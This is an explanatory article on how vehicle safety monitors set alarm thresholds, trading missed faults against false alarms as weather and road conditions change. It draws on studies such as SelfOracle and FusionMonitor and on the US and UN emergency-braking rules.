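# Adaptive alarm thresholds for vehicle safety monitors: missed faults and false alarms as driving and weather conditions change

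## What a safety monitor's alarm threshold does

A safety monitor checks a car's sensors or driving software while the car runs. At each moment it computes a *score*, which is higher when a fault looks more likely, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a limit called the *threshold*. The alarm may light a dashboard lamp, sound a warning, apply the brakes or make an automated driving system slow down. Speed, road and weather affect the score even when nothing is wrong, so a threshold that works on a dry day can cause too many false alarms in rain or miss faults in fog.

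In the broad sense, a *fault* is anything the monitor should catch: a broken or blinded sensor, perception software that has lost track of what is around the car, or driving that is about to end in a collision. ISO 26262, the international standard on functional safety in road vehicles, defines a fault more narrowly, as an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. Weather that prevents a working sensor from perceiving properly falls under a second standard, ISO 21448. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) calls both faults, because both corrupt what the perception software receives. Heavy rain may therefore be the fault itself for a monitor that reports degraded sensors, but for a monitor that looks for an imminent collision, it is a condition that disturbs the score. Engineers have to decide which it is before they can count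 a monitor's errors.

### Three kinds of monitor

Some monitors check whether sensor readings and vehicle motion are physically plausible. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, needs such checks on itself. *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023), a proposal by the US road-safety agencies NHTSA and FMCSA, would require stability control with malfunction detection on nearly all heavy vehicles. Many of these checks compute a *residual*, the difference between what a model of the vehicle predicts and what the sensors measure. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to the pedestrians and cars around the vehicle. Its monitor uses an object's speed and heading to predict where the object will be a fraction of a second later. It raises an alarm if the next measured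 position is further off than the measurement errors allow, or if the object seems to accelerate or turn faster than is physically realistic. A separate check places the points from a lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses, on a grid and compares them with the perception software's list of objects.

Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, built a monitor that grades a sensor's performance as good, moderate or poor. It bases the grade on properties such as the sharpness, brightness and contrast of a camera image, or the density and intensity of lidar points. For lidar and radar, it gives a separate grade for each two-metre band of distance, because a lidar in fog can work well nearby and badly further out.

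Other monitors watch learned software. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a monitor called *FusionMonitor* on simulated drives. It reads the internal messages of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. These messages contain the obstacles Apollo has detected, their predicted paths, Apollo's own planned path, and its steering and braking commands. From the last ten frames (a frame is one step of the software), *FusionMonitor* estimates the risk of a collision within the next three seconds as a number between 0 and 1. Some newer driving models output their reasoning in words along with a planned path, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that compare the reasoning with the path. Such a model produces a plan ten times a second, so a monitor has a tenth of a second for each check.

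Perception software such as an object detector can overlook a car, and the monitor can then fail to flag that error. The first error is a fault, and only the second is a miss. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) separates the two, and any count of alarms must do the same.

Collision-warning and emergency-braking triggers are the monitors that most drivers have met. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of November 2026, describes emergency braking as standard on almost all light vehicles in the United States. A simple trigger divides the distance to the car ahead by the closing speed. A gap of 40 metres closing at 20 metres a second leaves two seconds to collision, and the alarm goes off when that time falls below a cutoff. (The time shrinks as the danger grows, so the score is the time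 with its sign reversed.)

One product can contain more than one kind of monitor. The US rule for light vehicles, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a system that warns the driver and then brakes, and that continuously checks itself for malfunctions, including a blocked sensor. The rule also includes a test for false alarms. The car drives at 80 km/h toward a steel plate lying flat on the road and, in another run, between two stationary cars. The system must not add 0.25 g or more of braking in either run.

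### Misses, false alarms and the ROC curve

A threshold can lead to two kinds of error. A *miss* is a fault for which no alarm comes in time to act, and a *false alarm* is an alarm with no fault behind it. The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of faults that the monitor catches in time. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of fault-free moments that set off an alarm. A moment may be a frame, a window of several seconds, an hour or a kilometre, and the choice of unit can make the same monitor look excellent or intolerable. Buerkle and colleagues write that false alarms make the automated system less available and that a low detection rate lets perception errors through.

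A hypothetical monitor illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults. Suppose its scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for fault-free frames and 3 for faulty ones on a dry road. A threshold of 2 is two standard deviations above the fault-free centre and one below the faulty centre, so the monitor raises false alarms on 2.3% of fault-free frames and misses 15.9% of faulty ones. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises the false alarm rate to 15.9% and reduces the miss rate to 2.3%. Raising it to 3 reduces the false alarm rate to 0.1%, but the monitor then misses half of the faulty frames.

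Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve, the *receiver operating characteristic* or ROC curve, a name that comes from the radar engineers of the Second World War. Moving the threshold moves the monitor along its curve. Getting both fewer misses and fewer false alarms takes a better curve, and so better scores. For bell curves of equal width the whole ROC curve follows from one number, the distance *d* between the two centres:

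detection rate = Φ(*d* + Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate))

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ gives *x* for a known share. With *d* = 3 and 2.3% false alarms, the formula gives Φ(3 − 2) = Φ(1), or 84.1%, the same as for the dry-road monitor.

Monitors of real driving software have such curves too. At a simulated intersection, Cheng and colleagues set FusionMonitor's threshold so that it raised false alarms on 5% of safe frames, and it caught 76.3% of the frames that came within three seconds of a collision. With false alarms on 1% of safe frames, it caught 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points over three training runs. A time-to-collision trigger caught 21.6% at the first setting and 1.6% at the second. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe frame scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It was 96.5% for FusionMonitor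 and 66.3% for the trigger, where guessing would give 50%. Two bell curves of equal width with the same area under the ROC curve as FusionMonitor would give detection rates of 82% and 59% at those two settings, so the invented example only slightly overstates how well a trained monitor detects unsafe frames.

The curve doesn't show how rare faults are. In the highway scenario of the same experiment, 2.7% of the test frames were unsafe. At the 5% setting, only about one in five alarmed frames was truly unsafe, even though a quarter of those simulated drives ended in a crash, a much higher share than on any real road. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) explains that because collisions are so uncommon, only a small proportion of even a sensitive system's alarms will be true.

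### What speed, road and weather do to the sensors

Cameras depend on outside light, and according to Possenti and colleagues they can be impaired by glare, a low sun, condensation on the lens, raindrops that cover part of the view and the loss of contrast in fog. Sezgin and colleagues drove a car towards a fixed camera, radar and lidar in a test hall, under artificial rain and in fog with a visibility of about 8 metres. In daylight fog, a common object detector recognised the car with its usual confidence only at short range. In the dark it often failed to detect the car at all, although the hall was lit only by the car's own lamps and was darker than many streets. *ObsDriveBench* (2026), a test of driving models in bad weather, also gives reduced contrast as the usual effect on cameras, but among the daylight images from this hall, the foggy ones had the highest contrast. A monitor that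 used low contrast as its warning sign would therefore have rated those foggy images as better than the ones taken in clear air.

A lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. Fog, rain and snow scatter its pulses, which shortens its range and reduces the number of points it returns. Dirt or ice on its window blocks the pulses. In the test hall, the lidar returned about 14,000 points from the ground in dry air, 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. Fog droplets right in front of the sensor probably send the pulses back before they reach the ground, while in rain the puddles probably deflect them.

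Bad weather affects radar less than the other sensors, though radar shows shapes only coarsely. It detected the test car even in heavy rain, with somewhat fewer detections than on a dry day. It also detected the raindrops, out to about 5 metres in light rain and 11 metres in heavy rain. Water or dirt on the radar's cover weakens the signal, and highly reflective surroundings can make it detect objects that are not there, called ghost targets.

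Speed magnifies prediction errors. In the motion check of Buerkle and colleagues, a small uncertainty about an object's heading becomes a large uncertainty about its next position when the object is fast. The smallest constant speed error that the check can detect therefore grows with the object's speed, except when the object is very slow. In their simulations, the check reliably caught constant errors only above 6 metres a second, about twice the size they had described as typically dangerous. It caught intermittent errors at 2 metres a second, because a sudden jump in speed also breaks the limit on acceleration. A rough road shakes the sensors and can slowly shift their alignment. A wet or icy road changes how the car responds to steering and brakes, which changes the residual of any check that assumes dry grip.

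The official test conditions in eCFR require a dry, smooth track and clean sensors, with no rain, snow or fog and no driving towards a low sun. The tests do include pedestrians in the dark. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, NHTSA found that the cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency has proposed moving the main deadline for the standard from 2029 to 2031 and is asking for data on false braking. Passing the tests will show that a car's thresholds suit a dry track by day and partly by night, but how they behave in heavy rain is left to the manufacturer.

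### The same threshold in rain

If rain raises the invented monitor's healthy scores by 1, so that they centre on 1, and the threshold stays at 2, false alarms rise from 2.3% of fault-free frames on a dry road to 15.9%, about seven times as many. The natural remedy is to raise the threshold to 3. Whether that works depends on how the rain has changed the faulty scores, which a driver annoyed by the alarms cannot know.

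| Conditions | Healthy centre | Faulty centre | Threshold | False alarms (share of healthy frames) | Misses (share of faulty frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Rain lifts both | 1 | 4 | 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Rain lifts both | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Rain lifts healthy scores only | 1 | 3 | 2 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Rain lifts healthy scores only | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.3% | 50% |
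| Fog lowers faulty scores only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| Fog lowers faulty scores only | 0 | 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

If the centre of the faulty scores also rises, to 4, the higher threshold restores both dry-road rates. The centres are still 3 apart, so the ROC curve is unchanged, and the old threshold had only put the monitor at a different point on it. If the faulty scores stay centred at 3, the higher threshold brings the false alarm rate back down, but the monitor misses 50% of faults. The centres are now only 2 apart, which puts the monitor on a lower ROC curve, where no threshold achieves both dry-road rates. Bad weather can shift the scores, reduce their separation, or do both, and a new threshold can correct only for the shift.

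The fog rows are perhaps the most worrying. The share of missed frames triples, but the healthy scores do not change, so the false-alarm rate stays at 2.3% and everything seems normal.

The lidar counts from the test hall suggest that real weather both shifts a monitor's readings and narrows the gap between a clean sensor and a faulty one. If a monitor counts ground points and dirt blocks half of the lidar's beams, the count on a dry road would fall from 14,000 to about 7,000, and an alarm set to go off below 10,000 would catch it. In rain, a clean lidar returns only 8,000 points, so the same alarm would sound constantly. Lowering the limit to 6,000 would stop these false alarms, but the gap between a clean and a half-blocked lidar is now about 4,000 points instead of 7,000, and in fog it is about 1,000. Unless the random scatter from frame to frame shrinks in proportion, the two become harder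 to tell apart. Ordinary drives in the rain would reveal the shift in readings. To measure the gap, engineers also need faults in the rain, either real or deliberately injected, which are much harder to record.

Engineers deal with a score that moves with the conditions in three main ways. They can keep one fixed threshold and accept, or design around, its errors in bad weather. They can compute the threshold from physics, using the car's speed, the road's grip and the known sensor noise. Or they can learn it from recorded driving, so that it follows patterns nobody has written down as a formula. People who favour different approaches disagree on three questions. The first is whether adapting the threshold really catches more faults or mostly trades misses for false alarms along the same curve. The second is whether a vehicle can recognise the conditions that call for a different threshold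 when the weather degrades the sensors it would use to do so. The third is how many false alarms one avoided miss is worth. This number, called the cost ratio and written λ, is needed to determine which point on the curve is right.

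## How false alarms and missed faults are counted in driving

A false-alarm rate of 1% can mean an alarm every ten seconds, every five minutes or once in a hundred trips, depending on what it is a percentage of. The cost ratio λ compares false alarms with misses, so it has no meaning until both have a unit.

### From frames to hours

The table converts typical figures into false alarms per hour for a car assumed to average 50 km/h, make half-hour trips and run its monitor ten times a second.

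| Reported figure | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|
| 1% of frames | 360 alarmed frames |
| 1% of three-second windows | 12 |
| 1 per 100 km | 0.5 |
| 1% of trips | 0.02 |
| 1 complaint a year per 1,000 cars sold | unknown |

The 360 alarmed frames could be 360 separate beeps or, because consecutive frames look almost alike, one alarm lasting 36 seconds. The same uncertainty affects any conversion from frames to windows. Suppose a monitor raises false alarms on 1% of frames, and a three-second window counts as alarmed if any of its 30 frames does. Then 26% of windows would contain an alarm if the frames were independent (1 − 0.99³⁰), but only 1% would if the frames in each window always raised alarms together. A real monitor lies somewhere in between, and its recorded scores are needed to determine where.

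The gap can be enormous. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* estimates the risk of hitting a stopped car, and assumes that one appears every 500 metres. At 40 km/h and ten frames a second, a car moves 1.1 metres per frame, so about one frame in 450 counts as an encounter. The paper puts the rate at which the object detector overlooks the stopped car at 23% of frames. If every such error caused a crash, as the paper cautiously assumes, there would be 18 crashes an hour. But the paper also gives the number of consecutive errors that a crash really takes, which is 14: nine before the tracking software loses the car and five more before it is too late to brake. If errors in successive frames were independent, 14 in a row would happen about once in ten million hours. The per-frame rate is the same in both calculations. (These are errors of the detector, but a monitor's misses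 and false alarms convert in the same way.)

A rate per image usually comes from a collection of separate photographs with no driving time between them, so it can't be converted to a rate per hour. It also depends on the mix of night, snow and sunshine in the collection. Rates per hour and per kilometre describe driving, but converting between them requires knowing the speed. One false alarm an hour is one every 120 km on a fast motorway and one every 20 km in city traffic. A rate per trip also depends on how long the trips are.

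The public dispute over sudden braking in Teslas is based on complaints per vehicle sold, the measure furthest from a false-alarm rate. If 400,000 cars each brake for nothing once a year and one driver in a thousand reports it, the authorities receive 400 complaints, or one per thousand cars. They could receive the same number if each car braked for nothing ten times a year but drivers reported a smaller share of the events.

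### Which seconds before a crash count

Counting misses in continuous driving requires deciding which moments call for an alarm. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) set out rules for this in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, where they tested SelfOracle, a monitor that scores how unfamiliar the camera image looks. They drove simulated cars through changing light, rain, snow and fog, and recorded every collision and departure from the road. The simulator produced 10 to 12 frames a second. For a crash at frame 1,000, their rules label the drive as follows.

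| Frames | Label | What an alarm counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 919 | Normal windows of 30 frames (about 3 seconds) | False alarm |
| 920–949 | Anomalous window | Detection |
| 950–999 | Reaction period (over 4 seconds) | Nothing |
| 1,001–1,060 | Healing period (over 5 seconds) | Nothing |

The reaction period leaves time for the driver or the software to act. An alarm two seconds before the crash therefore doesn't count as a detection, and the crash counts as a miss if no alarm sounded during the anomalous window. An alarm ten seconds before the crash counts as false, although a driver might call it an early warning. A longer reaction period would normally make detection harder. In this study it made little difference up to about six seconds, but Stocco and colleagues warn that this may be because the simulated weather worsened gradually and gave signs of trouble well in advance. A longer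 anomalous window would raise the detection rate by giving the monitor more time to sound its alarm, and some early alarms would count as true instead of false.

The healing period covers the seconds after a crash, when the simulator has put the car back on the road. Excluding this period removes alarms that belong to the earlier crash. It also removes crashes that soon follow another one, because neither the reaction period nor the anomalous window may overlap a healing period. A crash is counted only if at least 140 frames, or about 13 seconds, have passed since the last one. The published data contain 765 crashes and departures from the road, but the results for most versions of the monitor are based on 526 anomalous windows. This rule probably explains most of the difference. It excludes cases in which the car crashed repeatedly, which may be the worst driving in the experiment.

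Stocco and colleagues also assume that the first alarm starts a recovery, so further alarms change nothing. They therefore drop repeated false alarms from the analysis. In their published counts, one version of SelfOracle never raised an alarm at its stricter setting and had 16,242 normal windows. The version with the highest detection rate, 77%, had only 8,649 normal windows on the same drives. Of these, 1,027 were false alarms, which gives the reported false-alarm rate of 11.9% in the simulated weather. If the 7,593 missing windows were all repeated alarms, as the rule implies, the monitor was sounding an alarm in 8,620 of the 16,242 normal windows, or 53%.

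Both percentages describe the same drives. The alarm started 1,027 times and stayed on for about 25 seconds on average. The normal windows add up to about 13.5 hours, so it started 76 times an hour. Multiplying the reported 11.9% by the 1,200 windows in an hour would give 143, nearly twice the actual rate, because dropping the repeats also shrinks the total that the percentage refers to. The number of starts matters most if each alarm hands control to the driver, but for a warning lamp, the time it stays lit may matter more.

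Two monitors can have similar detection rates but do different jobs, because studies label the moments to be detected differently. At settings meant to give 5% false alarms, Cheng and colleagues' FusionMonitor caught 76.3% of unsafe frames, and Stocco and colleagues' SelfOracle caught 77% of anomalous windows. But Cheng and colleagues counted frames in the last three seconds before a collision, while Stocco and colleagues counted windows that ended more than four seconds before one, so the two figures cover periods that don't overlap.

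### Rare faults and true alarms

With three-second windows, an hour of driving has 1,200 windows, and a false-alarm rate of 1% means 12 false alarms an hour. Suppose a real fault comes once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 77% of them. In 1,000 hours it raises 12,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.77 true ones, so about one alarm in 15,600 is true. In general,

share of alarms that are true = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

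where *p* is the share of windows that come just before a fault, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate per window. Here *p* is one in 1.2 million.

The introduction to the SelfOracle paper also pairs 77% with 1%, but its results table lists 77% at the 5% setting, where the measured false alarm rate in ordinary conditions was 4.6%. At that rate, there would be 55 false alarms an hour, and about one alarm in 72,000 would be true.

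In the simulator, 28% of the alarms at that setting were true. The weather was bad enough that one window in 32 was anomalous, or one for every minute and a half of counted driving. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate may carry over to the road if conditions are similar, but the share of true alarms cannot. The formula then gives that share for any frequency of faults. For a sensor that slush blocks once every 20 hours in winter, the original detection rate of 77% and false-alarm rate of 1% would mean that about one alarm in 310 was true.

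By the same formula, if a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only one window in 1.6 million for half of all alarms to be true. Testing such a low rate takes a lot of driving. By a standard statistical rule, even showing with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of driving without a false alarm.

### Unfamiliar conditions and actual failures

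Whether an alarm in heavy rain is false depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. If it is meant to detect unfamiliar conditions, which researchers call *out-of-distribution* inputs, the alarm is correct whenever the training data included no such rain. A monitor meant to predict failures has raised a false alarm if the car drives through the rain safely. Stocco and colleagues used this second definition. But SelfOracle measures unfamiliarity, so some of the alarms in rain that they counted as false had correctly detected unfamiliar images.

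Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) illustrated the difference in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* with a simple simulation in which software balances a pole on a moving cart. They changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of the new settings, the pole stayed up even though the motion looked very unlike anything in training. A monitor that detects unfamiliar motion would have raised an alarm in all of those settings.

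A monitor that rejects unfamiliar images can also miss failures. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a detector that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, then checked how many of an image classifier's errors it would catch. Even when the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object the classifier had never learned, and so was bound to get wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most of the experiments, because the classifier also made errors on familiar images. With changes such as blur or brightness, the detector did worse and also rejected many correct answers. In one example, a brightness change reduced the classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so rejecting all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every error caught.

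Counting by outcome measures what matters to a driver, but it requires examples of failure. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that engineers have enough familiar driving data to measure how often a detector of unfamiliar conditions gives false alarms, but no representative sample of unfamiliar conditions to measure what share of them it catches. For a known condition, they can at least estimate the share caught. In the paper's hypothetical example, a component is approved only for Germany, and driving abroad makes up half of its improper uses. A location check that catches 99% of those cases then catches at least 49.5% of all improper uses.

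### Measures that leave out the threshold

Many studies compare monitors without choosing a threshold. They report the area under the ROC curve, or the false-alarm rate at the threshold that gives 95% detection. Some instead report the missed faults at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal cases. These measures show how well the scores separate faults from normal driving, but not whether a particular threshold will work in the rain.

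The invented monitor with bell-curve scores is an example. On a dry road, the area under its ROC curve is 98.3%, and its false-alarm rate at 95% detection is 8.8%. Rain that raises all its scores by 1 changes neither figure, but it causes about seven times as many false alarms if the threshold stays fixed at 2.

The area under the curve also averages over false-alarm rates that no driver would tolerate. One false alarm an hour is 0.08% of three-second windows, which is at the far left edge of the curve. If each score stands for one such window, the invented monitor catches only 44% of faults at that rate, even though its area is 98.3%. At one false alarm in 1,000 hours, it catches about 4%.

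Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how hard it is to find a good threshold for a monitor's scores. They took 24 monitors of image classifiers and nine kinds of disturbance, including blur, changed brightness and deliberate attacks. The thresholds worked best when the researchers set them using examples of the same disturbance that appeared in the test. Without such examples the monitors did worse, and adding a mixture of other disturbances did not make up the difference. The usual 95% rule, which sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct predictions, also gave a worse balance of errors than a threshold tuned for that balance. The tests used small pictures of objects and house numbers, so the size of the effect on a road is uncertain. But anyone who chooses a monitor by its published area under the curve or its false-alarm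 rate at 95% detection still has to find a threshold, perhaps before anyone has seen the fault.

### Safety gained and availability lost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed measures that describe the whole vehicle. *Safety gain* is the average improvement in safety from adding the monitor. *Residual hazard* is the danger that remains compared with perfect perception, and *availability cost* is the loss of useful driving. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the danger without a monitor. The simplest version scores every image as right or wrong. In that version, the detection rate is the safety gain divided by the share of images with errors, and the false-alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of images without errors.

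They applied the measures to a simulated car that had to stop for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. Its monitor checked the contrast of the camera image and looked for objects that appeared too suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car. In 53 runs they disturbed the image with smoke, rain, sun flare and other effects.

| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
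|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good when results are counted by image, catching about 76% of errors and raising false alarms on 9% of the error-free images. Over whole drives, it prevented half of the collisions but cut driving time by 80%. Each alarm ended the run, so even a modest false alarm rate per frame could cut off most of a 220-frame drive. A car that could set off again after a false alarm would lose less driving time. The simulation probably also overstates the safety gain, because the simulated car stopped instantly.

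A study can run the same scenarios with and without the monitor and compare the results, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes in its survey of the field. Such comparisons can also reveal false alarms that reduce safety. When Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for emergency drone landings, it sometimes rejected the only safe landing site. Unnecessary hard braking in front of a lorry is a similar case on the road.

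A low availability cost means little on its own, because a monitor that never raises an alarm has a cost of zero. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applied the same three measures to real road images and found a cost of only 0.03 for its own monitor when it counted only the dangerous errors. The safety gain was zero, so the monitor had caught none of those errors, although the paper presents the result as protection without loss of availability. A neural network in the same comparison had a small safety gain and a cost of 0.77. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but here the totals differ, so the smaller differences between monitors are not very reliable.

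Combining monitors catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of camera images for aircraft landing, the detector made errors on about 20% of images. Three kinds of monitor together rejected about half of those images but reduced availability by about 0.3. They therefore rejected roughly three good images for each bad one.

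### False-braking tests and the US timetable

Regulators count false alarms more crudely. According to the introduction to UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars and vans, weather and road grip can keep a system from performing as required. In the English copy published by MarkLines, false warnings and false braking in real traffic should not be frequent enough to encourage drivers to switch the system off, but this limit is given without a number or unit.

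The regulation adds a set of false-reaction scenarios. Japan objected in 2019 that these came from the rule for heavy vehicles on highways and that nobody had verified that they suited cars in towns, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Japan also questioned a clause that forbids any collision warning when no collision is imminent. The site's *UN R152* lists an amendment, in force since September 2021, that revised how authorities assess false reactions. France submitted another paper on false activation in September 2025, according to the site's *UN Regulation No. 152*.

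The US standard, FMVSS 127, tests for needless braking by having the car drive over a steel plate and between two stationary cars. According to eCFR, it limits only the braking in these tests, so a needless warning sound or light braking does not fail the car. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, from the test equipment supplier 4activeSystems, lists these two tests and six others in which the car must respond to a vehicle or pedestrian. A pass shows that the system can ignore a metal plate and a narrow gap on a dry, clear day. The tests give no rate of needless braking per hour or kilometre, and they leave out spray from a lorry, wet reflections, snow on the sensor and fog.

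Carmakers expect the standard to cause more false braking. In Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024), their trade association, several manufacturers and the supplier Bosch object to the high test speeds and strict requirements. Their concern is consistent with the ROC curve. If a carmaker cannot make its system better at separating real hazards from false ones, it can pass harder detection tests only by lowering the threshold, which causes more false braking. The two false-activation runs do little to discourage this. However, the companies have not measured the increase they predict, and they also have a financial reason to object because they would have to pay for better sensors.

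NHTSA adopted the standard on 9 May 2024 and made small changes that November in response to petitions (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed a two-year extension that would give major carmakers until 1 September 2031 and small manufacturers until 1 September 2032. NHTSA says it proposed the extension because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The proposal would also add a procedure for checking that a braking system detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver.

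Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the extension an "unnecessary delay" that endangers road users. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the extension in a final rule.

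## The case for one fixed threshold

Supporters of a fixed threshold accept that it causes more false alarms in rain than on a dry road. They argue that one number is easy to test, that it cannot drift, and that extra alarms in bad weather are useful because failures are also more common then.

Engineers choose a fixed threshold before the car goes on sale. They can run recorded drives through the monitor, count its errors and know that every car will use the same threshold. After a crash, an investigator with the recorded scores can check whether the alarm should have sounded. If the threshold was adaptive, the investigator also needs to know its value at that moment and which readings had moved it. Being able to check the monitor in these ways matters more as cars drive themselves. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous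 vehicles* (2026), the UN rules of 24 June 2026 require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. A safety case for an adaptive threshold would have to cover every value the threshold can take and the software that picks it.

Showing a rate below one false alarm in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of driving. A single threshold needs that test once, while ten thresholds for ten kinds of weather would each need their own. The single test only supports a claim about the average rate across its mix of weather, however. An engineer who wants to promise the same rate in fog still has to drive about 3,000 hours in fog, which reduces the saving.

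The argument about drift is that an adaptive threshold can miss faults that grow slowly. Suppose a monitor's score is normally 0.038 and its threshold is 0.065, and a film of dirt on the lens raises the score by 0.001 an hour. With a fixed threshold, the alarm sounds after 27 hours. A threshold that stays 0.027 above the average score of the past hour rises with the score, so the alarm never sounds.

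*Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) illustrates the risk outside cars. In one scenario, a fixed temperature limit missed none of 1,000 simulated overheating events. In another, where the motor's normal temperature did not drift, a detector designed to adapt missed 61 of 1,000. The scenarios differ, so these counts are not directly comparable. The fixed limit also gave later warnings, typically leaving less than a third as much time before the motor failed. Scores can also drift under a fixed threshold. For example, an ageing camera may raise the healthy scores a little every year, which would raise the false-alarm rate.

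Whether the extra alarms in rain are useful depends on what the score measures. If the score rises because rain makes a crash more likely, raising the threshold to keep false alarms constant removes useful warnings. If it rises only because rain makes the camera image look strange, the extra alarms don't indicate greater danger.

### Setting the threshold from nominal driving

Stocco and colleagues published a way to set a fixed threshold with SelfOracle in 2019, and researchers still use it. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), for example, includes SelfOracle at a 5% setting as a baseline.

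SelfOracle uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Stocco and colleagues trained it on images from nominal laps in a simulator. It learns to rebuild familiar scenes well, and it usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the two images:

score = (1/*N*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)²

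Here *xᵢ* is one colour value of one pixel in the camera image, *x′ᵢ* is the corresponding value in the rebuilt image, and *N* is the number of such values.

Scores vary from frame to frame even on a clear day, so the threshold has to allow for that variation. If the error in each pixel roughly follows a bell curve, the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a *gamma distribution*. This is a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. Two numbers determine it, the shape α and the rate β:

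*f*(*x*) = β^α *x*^(α−1) e^(−β*x*) / Γ(α)

Γ(α) is a constant that makes the area under the curve equal to 1. A computer finds the α and β that make the recorded nominal scores most likely. The engineer then picks an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and sets the threshold θ so that the area under the curve to its right equals ε. This gives θ = *F*⁻¹(1 − ε), where *F*(*x*) is the area under the curve to the left of *x*.

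In the example that Stocco and colleagues give, the fitted gamma curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392. The mean score is 15/392, or 0.038, and the standard deviation is √15/392, or 0.010. The threshold is about 0.065 for false alarms on 1% of frames, 0.056 for 5%, and 0.076 for 0.1%. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would have put the 1% threshold at 0.061. Because the bell curve ignores the gamma curve's long tail, that threshold would have produced false alarms on about 2% of frames, double the intended rate.

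SelfOracle averages the errors of the last *k* frames and compares that average with the threshold, so that one odd frame does not set off the alarm. With *k* = 10, a flash of glare that raises a single error to 0.10 among nine errors of 0.038 gives an average of only 0.044. Averaging also delays the alarm. If the error jumps from 0.038 to 0.080 and stays there, the average takes seven frames to pass 0.065, which is 0.6 to 0.7 seconds at the simulator's frame rate.

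Stocco and colleagues fitted the gamma curve to unsmoothed errors. Averaging also narrows the spread of the scores, so the real false-alarm rate per frame should be lower than ε. However, their test counted windows of 30 frames, and each window gives the score many chances to cross the threshold. These effects work in opposite directions, so a measured rate close to ε may be partly due to chance.

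### SelfOracle in rain, snow and fog

The test consisted of 72 simulations, one for each combination of three driving models, three tracks and eight conditions. One condition matched training. The other seven added a day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, or combined the day-night cycle with one kind of weather. The weather grew heavier and lighter again every 60 seconds, so the car drove through both mild and severe weather on each track.

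The table shows results for a variational autoencoder, the type with the highest detection rate overall. It monitored DAVE-2, an Nvidia neural network that steers using camera images. The rates are shares of three-second windows.

| Accepted false-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms in nominal conditions | False alarms in unexpected conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.0% | 4.2% | 13.4% |
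| 1% | 54.6% | 0.3% | 5.8% |

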